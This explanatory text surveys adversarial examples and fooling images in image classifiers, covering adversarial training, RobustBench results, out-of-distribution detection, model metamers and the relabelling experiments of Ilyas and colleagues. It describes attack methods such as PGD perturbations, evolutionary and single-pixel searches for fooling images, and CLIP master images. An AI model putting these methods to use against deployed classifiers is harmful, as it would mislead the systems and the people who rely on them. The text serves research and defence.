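$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(\mathbf{x},y)}\Big[\max_{\|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, \mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta}, y)\Big].$$

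The inner part finds the perturbation with the highest loss for each picture, given the current weights θ. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the average of that loss over the training pictures. The program alternates between the two, computing new perturbations each time the weights change. With seven steps of PGD per picture, training takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

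On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8 out of 255, the resulting network labelled 45.8% of pictures correctly under a 20-step PGD attack, while ordinary networks get essentially none right under attacks of this size. But its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training, so it made more than two and a half times as many mistakes on them.

Whether adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images depends on the task. It slightly improved accuracy on unaltered digits in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, and reduced it by less than half a percentage point in Mądry and colleagues' experiments on MNIST. Digits are easy to tell apart even after large changes. In harder datasets, some patterns predict the label of unaltered images but can be reversed by a small perturbation. Adversarial training pushes the network to give up this useful evidence.

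Most papers on robustness don't compare adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones, which makes it hard to see how much accuracy is lost. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) made this comparison for 186 adversarially trained networks, using ordinary networks of the same or a related design. The average loss of accuracy was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, and 8.5 points on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories. About half the comparisons used a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the loss on CIFAR-100 was 14.0 points. Only two networks did better than their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

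A developer who expects attacks might accept such a loss. For a school gun detector, it could mean more ordinary mistakes in exchange for protection against attacks, which played no part in the Kenwood alert.

### How much linearity explains

The linear explanation correctly predicts that even the simplest classifiers are vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a single weighted sum to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it was wrong on 1.6% of them. When they perturbed the images with ε at a quarter of the brightness range, its error rate rose to 99%. For this kind of classifier, the gradient sign method gives the most damaging perturbation that ε allows. To a person, the pattern it adds seems unrelated to 3s or 7s.

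The explanation also implies that wrong answers should fill broad regions. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a picture steadily in the direction of the gradient's signs, the logits changed in nearly straight lines and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range, which is strong evidence that wrong answers aren't confined to tiny pockets. Averaging the outputs of twelve separately trained networks helped little. The group was wrong on 91.1% of pictures altered to fool it, and on 87.9% of pictures altered to fool just one member.

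Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a network built from units that respond only near a stored pattern, which makes them far from linear. It was wrong on 55.4% of altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. They explained the difference in terms of precision and recall. A linear unit responds to anything far enough in a certain direction, so it catches most examples of its category but also many unrelated inputs. A unit tied to a stored pattern has high precision but misses examples that look different from the pattern. On this view, the "gibbon" output works well on ordinary photographs because few of them lie far in the gibbon direction unless they contain a gibbon. That makes it a gibbon detector if a detector only has to correlate with its category, but not if it has to respond to that category alone.

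But real networks are not linear enough for linearity to be the whole explanation. If they were, increasing ε in the gradient sign method would keep raising the error rate. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), the error rate on ImageNet stays between 63% and 69% as ε goes from 2 to 32. Extra gradient steps would also gain nothing if the network were just a weighted sum, but against Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, one step left 56.1% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly labelled and twenty steps left 45.8%. Mądry and colleagues also found harmful perturbations that pointed partly against the original gradient. But they agreed that the loss is often close to linear when ε is small, so linearity probably explains the panda better than it explains large perturbations.

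Whether a small perturbation can change the label depends on the sum of the sizes of the weights compared with the gap between the logits, although the formula $\varepsilon m n$ can suggest that having many pixels is itself the problem. Suppose that someone doubles the width and height of every picture by copying each pixel into a block of four. Each picture now has four times as many numbers, but a classifier can produce the same scores with weights a quarter as large. The most damaging shift is then $\varepsilon \times (m/4) \times 4n = \varepsilon m n$, the same as before. Ordinary training doesn't directly keep the sum of the sizes of the weights small.

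High dimensions help explain why random and chosen changes differ in their effects, and some researchers consider them the main explanation. Stevinson and colleagues credit this view to Gilmer and colleagues. To see how it works, suppose that the boundary between "panda" and "gibbon" is roughly flat near a photograph, and that random noise of a certain length pushes the photograph across it once in a hundred tries. If the photograph consists of 150,528 numbers, the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary is typically only 1/388 of the noise's length. About once in a hundred tries, that part is at least 2.3 times as long. The distance to the boundary is therefore 2.3/388, or 0.6%, of the length of the noise, and an attacker who knows the direction needs a change only that long. If the network were so reliable that noise fooled it only once in a million tries, the distance would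 still be only 1.2% of the noise's length.

This argument makes it much less surprising that tiny perturbations can change a classifier's output, and it doesn't require the network to be linear everywhere. It doesn't explain why perturbations transfer between networks, though, because two networks could both have a nearby decision boundary but in different directions.

Other researchers focus on where training puts the boundary. Mądry and colleagues illustrate this with points of two colours on a sheet of paper. A straight line separates the points, which is all ordinary training requires. But if each point stands for a picture, the allowed perturbations form a small square around it, and the line cuts through some of the squares. A line that goes around every square has to bend much more. Deep networks can form such a boundary, but a single weighted sum can only form a straight one. Their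 experiments fit this account: larger networks resisted PGD better after adversarial training, while very small ones assigned every picture to the same category. An adversarially trained network still consists of the same nearly linear units, so having linear parts does not by itself determine how vulnerable a network is.

These accounts are compatible. The linear account describes how small changes add up, the geometric account explains why random tests miss the harmful ones, and the boundary account explains why training does not remove the vulnerability. Transfer, in which an image altered to fool one network also fools another, is the hardest thing to explain. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that all networks trained on the same task resemble the same simple linear classifier. To test this, they altered digits to fool a deep network and then showed them to a single-layer network.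 When both networks were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. But across all the altered digits that fooled the deep network, the single-layer network gave the same wrong answer only 54.6% of the time, and the researchers acknowledged that their hypothesis did not explain every shared mistake.

Networks also agree less on the wrong label in larger tests. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested large networks on a large collection of pictures in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They found it easy to produce pictures that several networks mislabelled, but when they aimed for a particular wrong label with existing methods, other networks almost never gave that label. So different networks are more likely to mislabel the same picture than to give it the same wrong label. A fuller explanation would have to identify what different networks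 learn in common that people don't see. It could be patterns in the data that do predict the labels, or similar overlaps between the directions in which networks store features, as Stevinson and colleagues propose.

### Robustness in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks how well classifiers resist small perturbations. Its standard test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. Outside researchers can submit stronger ones. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network still labels correctly under attack. The table shows the best listed networks.

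| Test | Largest change per number | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | RobustBench |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | Bunzel |

An ordinary network on the CIFAR-10 list labels 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly but 0.0% of attacked ones, where guessing would get 10%. Mądry and colleagues' network scores 44.04% on attacked pictures, close to the figure they reported, so their result has held up under years of stronger attacks. Many other defences have not held up. Four published between 2019 and 2020 label around 90% of unaltered pictures correctly but less than 2% of attacked ones.

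The ImageNet figure of 62.12% may be too high. It is an AutoAttack result for a network modified with MeanSparse, a method applied after adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists a MeanSparse network at 75.28% under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under a stronger attack, which puts it behind the leader. In general, robust accuracy can only fall as people find better attacks, unless someone proves that no perturbation within the limit can succeed. The only network on the CIFAR-10 list with such a guarantee has 32.24% provable robust accuracy and labels 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly.

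Progress on the leaderboard has also stalled. Bunzel noted in July 2026 that its newest network dates from 2024, so the figures, though the best on the standard tests, may not be the best that current methods could achieve. The leading CIFAR-10 network needed 300 million synthetic training pictures for a task with ten categories, and small perturbations still fool it on about one in five of the pictures it would otherwise get right.

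All these tests use classifiers with a fixed list of categories, so they do not measure whether a perturbation would change how a current vision-language model describes a picture. Such a model produces free-form text, so there is no single correct label whose loss an attacker must raise. Researchers would first have to decide which changes in a description count as errors.

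## Noise classified as a lion, and other inputs that belong to no listed category

A fooling image means nothing to a person, but a classifier assigns it to a category with high confidence. Unlike an adversarial perturbation, which starts from a photograph of something on the classifier's list, a fooling image need not start from a photograph at all. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced images that look like television static but that AlexNet labelled "lion" with near certainty. Their original aim was to find images that scored highly in each category, and they had hoped that people would recognise the results.

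### Images bred for high confidence

The search imitated natural selection. For each category, a program kept the image that had received the highest confidence so far. It picked one of these images at random, made random changes to it and ran the result through the network. If the new image received a higher confidence in any category than that category's current best, it replaced it.

The program stored images in two ways. With the direct encoding, every pixel had its own numbers, which began as random noise and changed independently. With the indirect encoding, a small compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) calculated each pixel's colour from its position. CPPNs use functions such as sine waves and bell curves, so they tend to draw stripes, symmetrical shapes and repeated motifs. They can also draw recognisable pictures, since both people and AlexNet could often recognise the images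 CPPNs had already produced on PicBreeder, a website where visitors choose which images reproduce.

Nguyen and colleagues tried both encodings on AlexNet and on LeNet, a small network that reads MNIST digits.

| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 10 digits | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet, 10 digits | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet, 1,000 categories | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
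| AlexNet, 1,000 categories | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |

None of the digit images looked like handwriting. Static usually failed to fool AlexNet, but for 45 of the 1,000 categories the search found static that AlexNet classified with at least 99% confidence. A third method, gradient ascent, also reached 99.99% confidence on AlexNet. Like the attacks on the panda, it follows the gradient, but it raises the confidence in a chosen category and doesn't limit how far the picture may change.

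The CPPN images suggest which features the network was responding to. The "starfish" image had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, the "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image needs only the features that distinguish its category from the others, and can lack the category's other typical features. In many images, erasing some copies of a repeated motif lowered the confidence slightly, so the extra copies had added to it. A photograph with that many buttons would be odd, but little in the network's training had taught it to lower its confidence in "remote control" for that reason.

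Networks partly share these features. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images on one AlexNet and tested them on another that differed only in its random starting weights. The two networks gave the same label to 64% of the images, but both had at least 99% confidence for only 6%. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, the labels matched for only about one image in five, which is still far above chance with 1,000 categories.

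Researchers dispute whether the images mean nothing to people. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could choose the machine's label from a set of alternatives, even for supposedly unrecognisable images. A reply, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, attributes much of this to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the limited choice of answers. Agreement fell to near chance in experiments that controlled for these factors. Someone who must choose between "starfish" and "piano" for an orange pattern on blue can guess the network's answer without seeing a starfish, so Zhou and Firestone's result doesn't show that people see the labelled object in the image.

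Later networks are no safer. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (*SPOOF*, 2025) repeated the experiment on AlexNet, on ResNet-50 (a deeper convolutional network) and on ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer, which relates patches of the picture to one another). With the original settings, the median confidence for static was 29% on ResNet-50 and 95% on ViT-B/16. They also tried a much simpler search that starts with a black picture, changes one colour value of one random pixel at a time, and keeps each change that raises the confidence. After 50,000 attempts per category, the median confidence was at least 96.9% on all three networks, and the search had changed less than 4% of the picture.

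### Retraining with a category for fooling images

Adding a separate category for fooling images did not protect LeNet from them. Nguyen and colleagues added 6,000 fooling images to the MNIST training set as an eleventh category, retrained the network and ran the search again. The new search found images that the retrained network classified with 99.99% confidence. They repeated the cycle until they had 15 networks and fooling images made up a quarter of the training set. The last network was as easy to fool as the first.

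On ImageNet, retraining with 9,000 fooling images worked much better, and the median confidence that CPPN images could reach fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable PicBreeder pictures in the "fooling images" category. It had apparently learned to detect the style of CPPN drawings, whether or not a person could recognise them.

Gupta and colleagues tested the same remedy with 10,000 training images per network. The table compares the median confidence before and after retraining.

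| Network | Encoding | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | CPPN | 88.1% | 11.7% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| AlexNet | CPPN | 90.8% | 84.0% | Gupta and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | CPPN | 51.6% | 60.1% | Gupta and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | Direct | 79.5% | 2.6% | Gupta and colleagues |
| ViT-B/16 | CPPN | 79.5% | 75.4% | Gupta and colleagues |
| ViT-B/16 | Direct | 99.5% | 99.95% | Gupta and colleagues |

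The two AlexNet results differ greatly, probably because Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer. The new category could therefore use only features that the network had already learned for telling photographs apart. On ResNet-50, retraining did stop static, but the single-pixel search still reached 99.7% with three times as many attempts.

### Why confidence can grow with distance from the data

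Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a common type of classifier becomes more confident, not less, as its input gets further from anything in the training set. These networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), the units with a cut-off at zero described at the start.

Each ReLU is either on or off for a given input. As long as none of them switches, the layers collapse into a single weighted sum for each category:

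$$z_c = \mathbf{v}_c \cdot \mathbf{x} + a_c.$$

The space of inputs therefore divides into regions, each with its own weights $\mathbf{v}_c$ and constants $a_c$. There are finitely many regions, and they are convex, which means that a straight line that leaves one can never come back to it. Now take an input $\mathbf{x}$ and multiply all its numbers by a growing factor α, which moves it outwards along a ray from the origin. The ray can cross only so many regions, so it eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the logits of categories $c$ and $d$ is

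$$z_c(\alpha\mathbf{x}) - z_d(\alpha\mathbf{x}) = \alpha\,(\mathbf{v}_c - \mathbf{v}_d)\cdot\mathbf{x} + (a_c - a_d).$$

The first part grows in proportion to α, and the second stays fixed. As α increases, the category with the largest $\mathbf{v}_c \cdot \mathbf{x}$ eventually has the highest score, and its softmax confidence approaches one. Suppose there are two categories with equal constants and a gap of 0.5 at α = 1.

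| Factor α | Gap between logits | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 2 | 1 | 73% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 10 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 20 | 10 | 99.995% |

Nothing about the input has come to resemble the winning category more closely. It has the same pattern throughout, with larger numbers.

The theorem requires every operation before softmax to be piecewise linear, which covers convolutions, ReLUs and the usual ways of pooling neighbouring values. It also requires that no two categories have identical weights in a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak requirement for a trained network. The result holds for almost every direction, because two categories could tie exactly along a few. It also depends on input values growing without limit, which is impossible in a picture because pixel brightness has a maximum.

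The theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, but they found that scaling worked on images anyway. They scaled up random noise until a network was 99.9% confident in its classification, which took a median factor of 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10. They then clipped the pixel values to the permitted range, and that network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the resulting images. At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values in such an image would be at full brightness, so it would look nearly white with darker specks.

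The argument can't fully explain fooling images. Vision transformers contain operations that are not piecewise linear, so the theorem doesn't cover ViT-B/16, the network that static fooled most easily. Nguyen and colleagues offered a more general explanation. A classifier only needs boundaries that separate the categories, and the region it assigns to "lion" can be far larger than the part that lion photographs occupy. A search that moves deep into that region can produce images that the classifier labels "lion" with high confidence, even though they are far from any lion photograph.

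Other designs are less confident far from the training data. Hein and colleagues proved that if every unit responds only near a stored training example, all the logits approach zero far from those examples, and softmax gives every category equal probability. For ordinary networks, they proposed training on noise images with equal probabilities as the target. A stronger version first uses PGD to find the image near each noise image that the network classifies most confidently, then trains on that image. The table shows the average top confidence of a network trained on the ten CIFAR-10 categories.

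| Input | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | Trained on worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Noise | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Photographs of house numbers | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The stronger version almost eliminated confident answers to noise without raising the error rate on CIFAR-10. It made no difference for photographs from CIFAR-100, which look much like the network's training pictures but come from categories it had never seen. The CIFAR-100 result matters most in practice because a camera is far more likely to record an unlisted object than noise.

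### Photographs chosen because a classifier was confident

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) assembled ImageNet-O, a test set of photographs that belong to no listed category. They started with ImageNet-22K, a larger collection from which the usual 1,000 ImageNet categories are drawn, and removed those categories. They ran the remaining photographs through a ResNet-50, kept those it assigned to a listed category with high confidence, and picked 2,000 clear ones by hand. Some show a Tyrannosaurus rex, which is not on the list, although triceratops is.

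To test whether low confidence reveals the outliers, the researchers mixed these photographs with ordinary test images and ranked them all by the classifier's confidence, lowest first. The score is the precision in identifying outliers, averaged over all levels of recall. ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, while random ranking would score about 16.67%, the share of outliers in the mixture.

That figure mostly reflects how the photographs were chosen. If a test set includes only images that a network classifies confidently, the network's confidence can't be used to identify them as unusual. The same filter would have produced the same kind of test set whether ResNet-50 was confident about half of all unlisted objects or one in a thousand, provided there were enough photographs to search. ImageNet-O therefore shows that such photographs exist, but not how common they are.

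The results for other networks are more informative because they were not used in the selection. ResNet-152 scored 18.0% and the vision transformer DeiT-base scored 24.8%, where a perfect score is 100%, so different networks evidently make many of the same confident mistakes.

Selecting images for the classifier's confidence also brings in photographs that the classifier got right, because a picture filed under an unlisted category may also contain a listed object. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) used the results of an earlier check of 400 ImageNet-O images, which removed every image that contained a listed object and left 309.

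Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested newer networks with 21 methods for detecting outliers. For each method, they set the threshold so that it accepted 95% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, then measured the share of outliers it also accepted. The table gives the lowest share for any method. EVA02-L is the most accurate of their eight classifiers on ordinary pictures.

| Test set | Outliers accepted, ResNet-50 | Outliers accepted, EVA02-L |
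|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 59.4% | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 64.1% | 18.8% |
| ImageNet-O | 69.2% | 18.0% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 80.2% | 65.0% |

Every image in NINCO and ImageNet-OOD was inspected to exclude listed objects. ImageNet-O is harder than either for ResNet-50, but not for EVA02-L, as one would expect if the selection of ImageNet-O's images had exploited some weaknesses peculiar to ResNet-50. But the improvement from 69.2% to 18.0% probably exaggerates the progress, because EVA02-L trained on ImageNet-21K, whose roughly 21,000 categories overlap with ImageNet-O. Hendrycks and colleagues had warned that such training makes their test trivial.

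The last row comes from a new test set of 655 photographs taken from ImageNet's validation set, where they had wrong labels. One, labeled "electric ray", shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish. This set also has a selection effect, because it contains only pictures that people had mistaken for a listed object. It therefore measures how well networks reject close lookalikes, which is harder than rejecting unlisted objects in general.

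### Images that a network treats as equivalent

A fooling image only needs to receive high confidence, as a real photograph does. Its activity in the hidden layers may still be unusual, in which case an outlier detector could flag it. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) describes images whose hidden-layer activity also matches that of a photograph.

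Feather and colleagues recorded the activity of one layer in response to a photograph. Keeping the network's weights fixed, they then used gradients to adjust random noise until it produced nearly the same activity in that layer. They called the result a model metamer, after the term for colours that differ physically but look identical. Because later layers take their input from earlier ones, the network also gives the metamer the photograph's label. They kept only metamers that received the same label as the photograph and matched its activity far more closely than two random photographs match each other.

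They then asked people to sort the metamers into 16 categories, where guessing would be right about 6% of the time. People could recognise metamers from early layers, but did little better than chance on those from the last layers of all ten standard networks tested. Many late-layer metamers looked like noise. Networks trained without category labels gave similar results, so the labels are not the cause.

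A classifier has to ignore some differences, or it could not recognise a cat in a new pose. Metamers show that these networks also ignore differences that matter a great deal to people. Which of these differences a network ignores depends largely on the network. When other networks failed to recognise one network's metamer, people tended to fail too. Adversarial training made metamers from late layers easier for people to recognise, but they were still harder to recognise than photographs.

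Metamers also limit outlier detection. A detector that uses only the matched layer or later ones gets almost the same numbers for the metamer as for the photograph, so it can't reject one and reliably accept the other. To tell them apart, it would have to use earlier layers or the image itself.

### Thresholds, outlier detectors and extra names

The simplest safeguard is to reject any picture whose top confidence is below a threshold. This fails on fooling images that score 99%, and it often fails on photographs. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks with methods that use only the logits or confidences. When set to accept 95% of ordinary pictures, the methods also accepted more than 60% of the outliers on average. One reason is that many ordinary ImageNet pictures show two listed objects, which splits the confidence between them and lowers the top confidence for a familiar picture.

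When outliers are rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. If one picture in 100 is an outlier and the detector does as well as the best method for EVA02-L did on ImageNet-O, only about one in seven of the pictures it rejects is an outlier.

Other detectors measure how far a picture's hidden activity lies from the activity typical of each category. To find the best that any such method could do, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hidden activity of both ordinary pictures and outliers. Even this classifier could not fully separate the two. A real detector would not have examples of the outliers in advance, so its designers would also have to guess which of the many differences in activity matter, and the useful ones vary from one kind of outlier to another.

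Generative models learn how probable each picture is. Li and colleagues argue that this probability is the wrong quantity for identifying outliers, though Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that fooling images could be recognised by their low probability. If ordinary inputs are numbers scattered around 0 and outliers are numbers scattered equally widely around 2, a perfect model of the ordinary inputs gives −2 and 2 the same low probability, although 2 is far more likely to be an outlier. Telling them apart also requires knowing how outliers are distributed. In Li and colleagues' experiments, models that fitted the ordinary pictures better were not consistently better at detecting outliers.

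Adding a "none" category leaves the same gap in what the network has learned. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly classified bottles and cans as "other", but not reliably hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

Networks that compare pictures with written names offer a more flexible version of "none", because someone can add names without collecting photographs. If $a(\mathbf{x}, c)$ is the exponential of the scaled similarity between picture $\mathbf{x}$ and name $c$, the score is the share that goes to the listed names:

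$$s(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\sum_{\text{listed}} a(\mathbf{x},c)}{\sum_{\text{listed}} a(\mathbf{x},c) + \sum_{\text{extra}} a(\mathbf{x},m)}.$$

The picture in the first example that may show an airplane had logits of −4 for cat, −6 for dog and −7 for truck, which gave "cat" a probability of 84%. If "airplane" is added as a fourth category with a logit of 0, the original three together get only about 2%, and the detector can reject the picture.

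Rozumnyi and colleagues tried this with eight such networks on their 655 lookalikes. The table gives the average share of outliers that the networks accepted.

| Extra names | Outliers accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 77.8% |
| 5,000 dictionary words unlike the listed names | 74.6% |
| About 19,600 near relatives of the listed categories, written by GPT-5.4 | 58.6% |
| The correct names of the outliers in the test | 13.8% |

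The method in the last row isn't usable, since nobody knows the names beforehand, but its result indicates that the networks usually represent what distinguishes these objects. They lack the right name to compare with. The best usable combination of network and names still accepted 51% of the outliers.

Longer lists of names may also do little against deliberate attacks. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, 2023) describes single images that scored highly for many unrelated descriptions at once in CLIP, a network that scores how well images match text. An attacker could design such an image to score highly for the listed names.

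### Models that can decline to answer

A vision-language model replies in words, so it can answer "I don't know" or "none of these", but whether it does depends partly on how the question is asked. *VisionTrap* (2025) compares models' answers to unanswerable questions with and without a list of options. On one group of images, GPT-4o declined to answer 57% of the time with options and 89% without. A list of options seems to push a model towards picking one, much as softmax forces a classifier to choose among its categories.

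LLaVA, another model in the comparison, answered every question when given options and declined every one without them. A model that declines everything would also decline every unanswerable question, so the MM-UPD benchmark, one of several used in *Dr. No* (2026), tests models on pairs of questions. In one type of pair, the first question's options include the correct answer and the second's don't. The model gets credit only if it answers the first correctly and declines the second.

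Even then, the form of the test can give the model a hint. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) criticises benchmarks that offer "unanswerable" as an option or ask outright whether a question has an answer. Its own benchmark, VAD-R, uses unedited photographs that lack the evidence needed for an answer. It measures how often a model recognises this when asked, and how often it declines to answer without such a prompt. People who have no reason to suspect that a question is unanswerable depend on the model to decline unprompted.

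## A classifier trained only on images with wrong labels

Networks that share no training pictures still make many of the same mistakes on perturbed images, so they have probably learned something in common that people do not see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the networks have learned patterns that are good evidence of what a picture shows. On this view, the perturbation that makes a network classify a panda as a gibbon contains faint patterns that are more common in photographs of gibbons. To test this, they trained a network on pictures whose labels looked wrong to any person, and found that it could recognise ordinary photographs.

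### Useful patterns that are easy to reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled so that its average is zero and its variance is one. Suppose there are two categories, with $y = +1$ for cats and $y = -1$ for dogs. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label. For some positive ρ,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(\mathbf{x},y)}\big[\,y \cdot f(\mathbf{x})\,\big] \ge \rho.$$

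It is a robust feature if it stays useful after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every picture. For some positive γ,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(\mathbf{x},y)}\Big[\inf_{\boldsymbol{\delta}\in\Delta(\mathbf{x})} y \cdot f(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta})\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

Here $\Delta(\mathbf{x})$ is the set of allowed changes, and "inf" means the lowest value the attacker can reach. A useful feature is non-robust if this average falls below zero, which means the attacker can make the feature point to the wrong category.

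An invented example shows why a classifier would rely on such a feature. A program takes two measurements from each picture. Within each category, the two measurements vary independently, each following a bell curve. The attacker may move the pair of measurements by a straight-line distance of 0.2.

| Measurement | Average for cats | Average for dogs | Spread | Usefulness | Usefulness under attack |
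|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| B | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.89 | −0.89 |

Cats and dogs differ much less on B than on A, but B distinguishes them more reliably because it varies so little within each category. The most accurate classifier weights each feature by its average divided by the square of its spread, which gives 1 for A and 40 for B. With B weighted so heavily, a tiny change to B in the picture has a large effect on the classifier's output.

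| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Uses A and B | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| Uses A only | 84.1% | 78.8% |

This is one way adversarial training can lower accuracy on unaltered pictures. Ilyas and colleagues prove a more general result for two bell-shaped clouds of data. The classifier is vulnerable because it measures distance relative to how much the data naturally vary, while the attacker's limit is set in plain pixel values. Adversarial training makes the classifier treat the data as if they varied more in every direction, which matters most for measurements like B.

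The definition of a non-robust feature is broader than the idea behind it. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that a feature could meet the definition just by adding a useless, easily altered number to a robust measurement. The part an attacker can reverse would then carry no information about the category. The relabelling experiment was meant to show that real networks rely on fragile patterns that do carry information.

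### Training on the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues first trained a network normally on CIFAR-10. For each training photograph, they picked a target category and computed a small perturbation that made the network classify the photograph as the target. They then labeled the altered photograph with the target category. A photograph that anyone would call a cat might now have the label "truck".

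The researchers trained a new network from scratch on only these mislabeled images, without the original labels. They then tested it on unperturbed photographs with the correct labels.

They chose the target labels in two ways. In one version, they picked each target at random, so about one photograph in ten kept its true label. In the other, they followed a fixed rule, such as labelling every cat "deer" and every deer "dog", so every label was wrong. The table compares the results with what we would expect if the second network had learned something else.

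| What the second network learned from | Test accuracy, random targets | Test accuracy, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Only what people see in the pictures | about 10% | about 0% |
| Only patterns that never occur in ordinary photographs | about 10% | about 10% |
| Actual result | 63.3% | 43.7% |

With random targets, the visible animal or vehicle doesn't help predict the label. The fixed rule is a harder test because the visible content perfectly predicts the wrong label in training. A network that learned to label cats as "deer" would misclassify every ordinary cat.

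Only the perturbations in these pictures correspond to the labels. If they were just static that exploited quirks of the first network, learning to recognise them would not help the second network classify ordinary photographs. It classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, so the "truck" perturbations, for example, must contain patterns that also occur in photographs of trucks. On a subset of ImageNet with a few broad categories, the accuracies were 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with the fixed rule. Networks trained on the correct labels scored 95.3% on CIFAR-10 and 96.6% on the ImageNet subset, so the perturbations contain much, but not all, of the useful information.

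Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile patterns from the training pictures. For each photograph, they recorded the activity in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. They then adjusted an unrelated photograph until it produced nearly the same activity, much as Feather and colleagues later did to make metamers. A new network trained normally on the adjusted photographs did well on ordinary photographs and resisted some attacks. When they used an ordinary network to make the pictures instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance. So the vulnerability depends partly on the training pictures, and ordinary training does not always produce it.

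This explains well why perturbations transfer between networks. Two networks trained on the same kind of photographs will learn many of the same fragile patterns, so a perturbation that alters those patterns will affect both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the pictures from the fixed-rule version. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by perturbations made for the original network.

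The result also makes it less clear that the network is malfunctioning when it labels the perturbed panda a gibbon. If the perturbation contains patterns that predict "gibbon", the network is responding to something that training selected it to respond to. The label is still wrong, but the training included no signal that the faint patterns mattered less than the fur and the face.

### Other ways the second network could have learned

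The journal *Distill* published several responses in 2019, along with replies. In one, Goh tested whether the perturbations had also slightly altered the robust features. A change too small for a person to notice may still shift every picture labelled "truck" slightly towards the visible features of trucks, and a network could learn from thousands of such shifts. Goh trained a classifier using only the robust features of the relabelled pictures. On ordinary photographs, it scored 23.5% when the training targets were random, but only 6.8% when they followed the fixed rule. Robust features therefore account for part of the 63.3% accuracy with random targets. The 43.7% with the fixed rule is much harder to explain that way, so it is better evidence that the classifier learned from non-robust features.

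Wallace objected that the second network may simply be copying the first, which had learned from correct labels. He collected unperturbed photographs that one network had misclassified and trained another on them, using the first network's wrong answers as labels. The second network still classified about half of the test photographs correctly. Wrong labels evidently contain information too, because a photograph of a cat that is misclassified as a dog usually has some doglike features.

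This makes the relabelling result easier to explain but does not refute it. The second network can learn from the first only through the pictures, and in the relabelled set the perturbations connect the pictures to the labels. Ilyas and colleagues got the same results from their rebuilt pictures when the new network had a different design, so the pictures do not simply encode one network's weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests that the perturbations work through useful features whose directions overlap inside the network. If so, another network could also learn from the perturbations.

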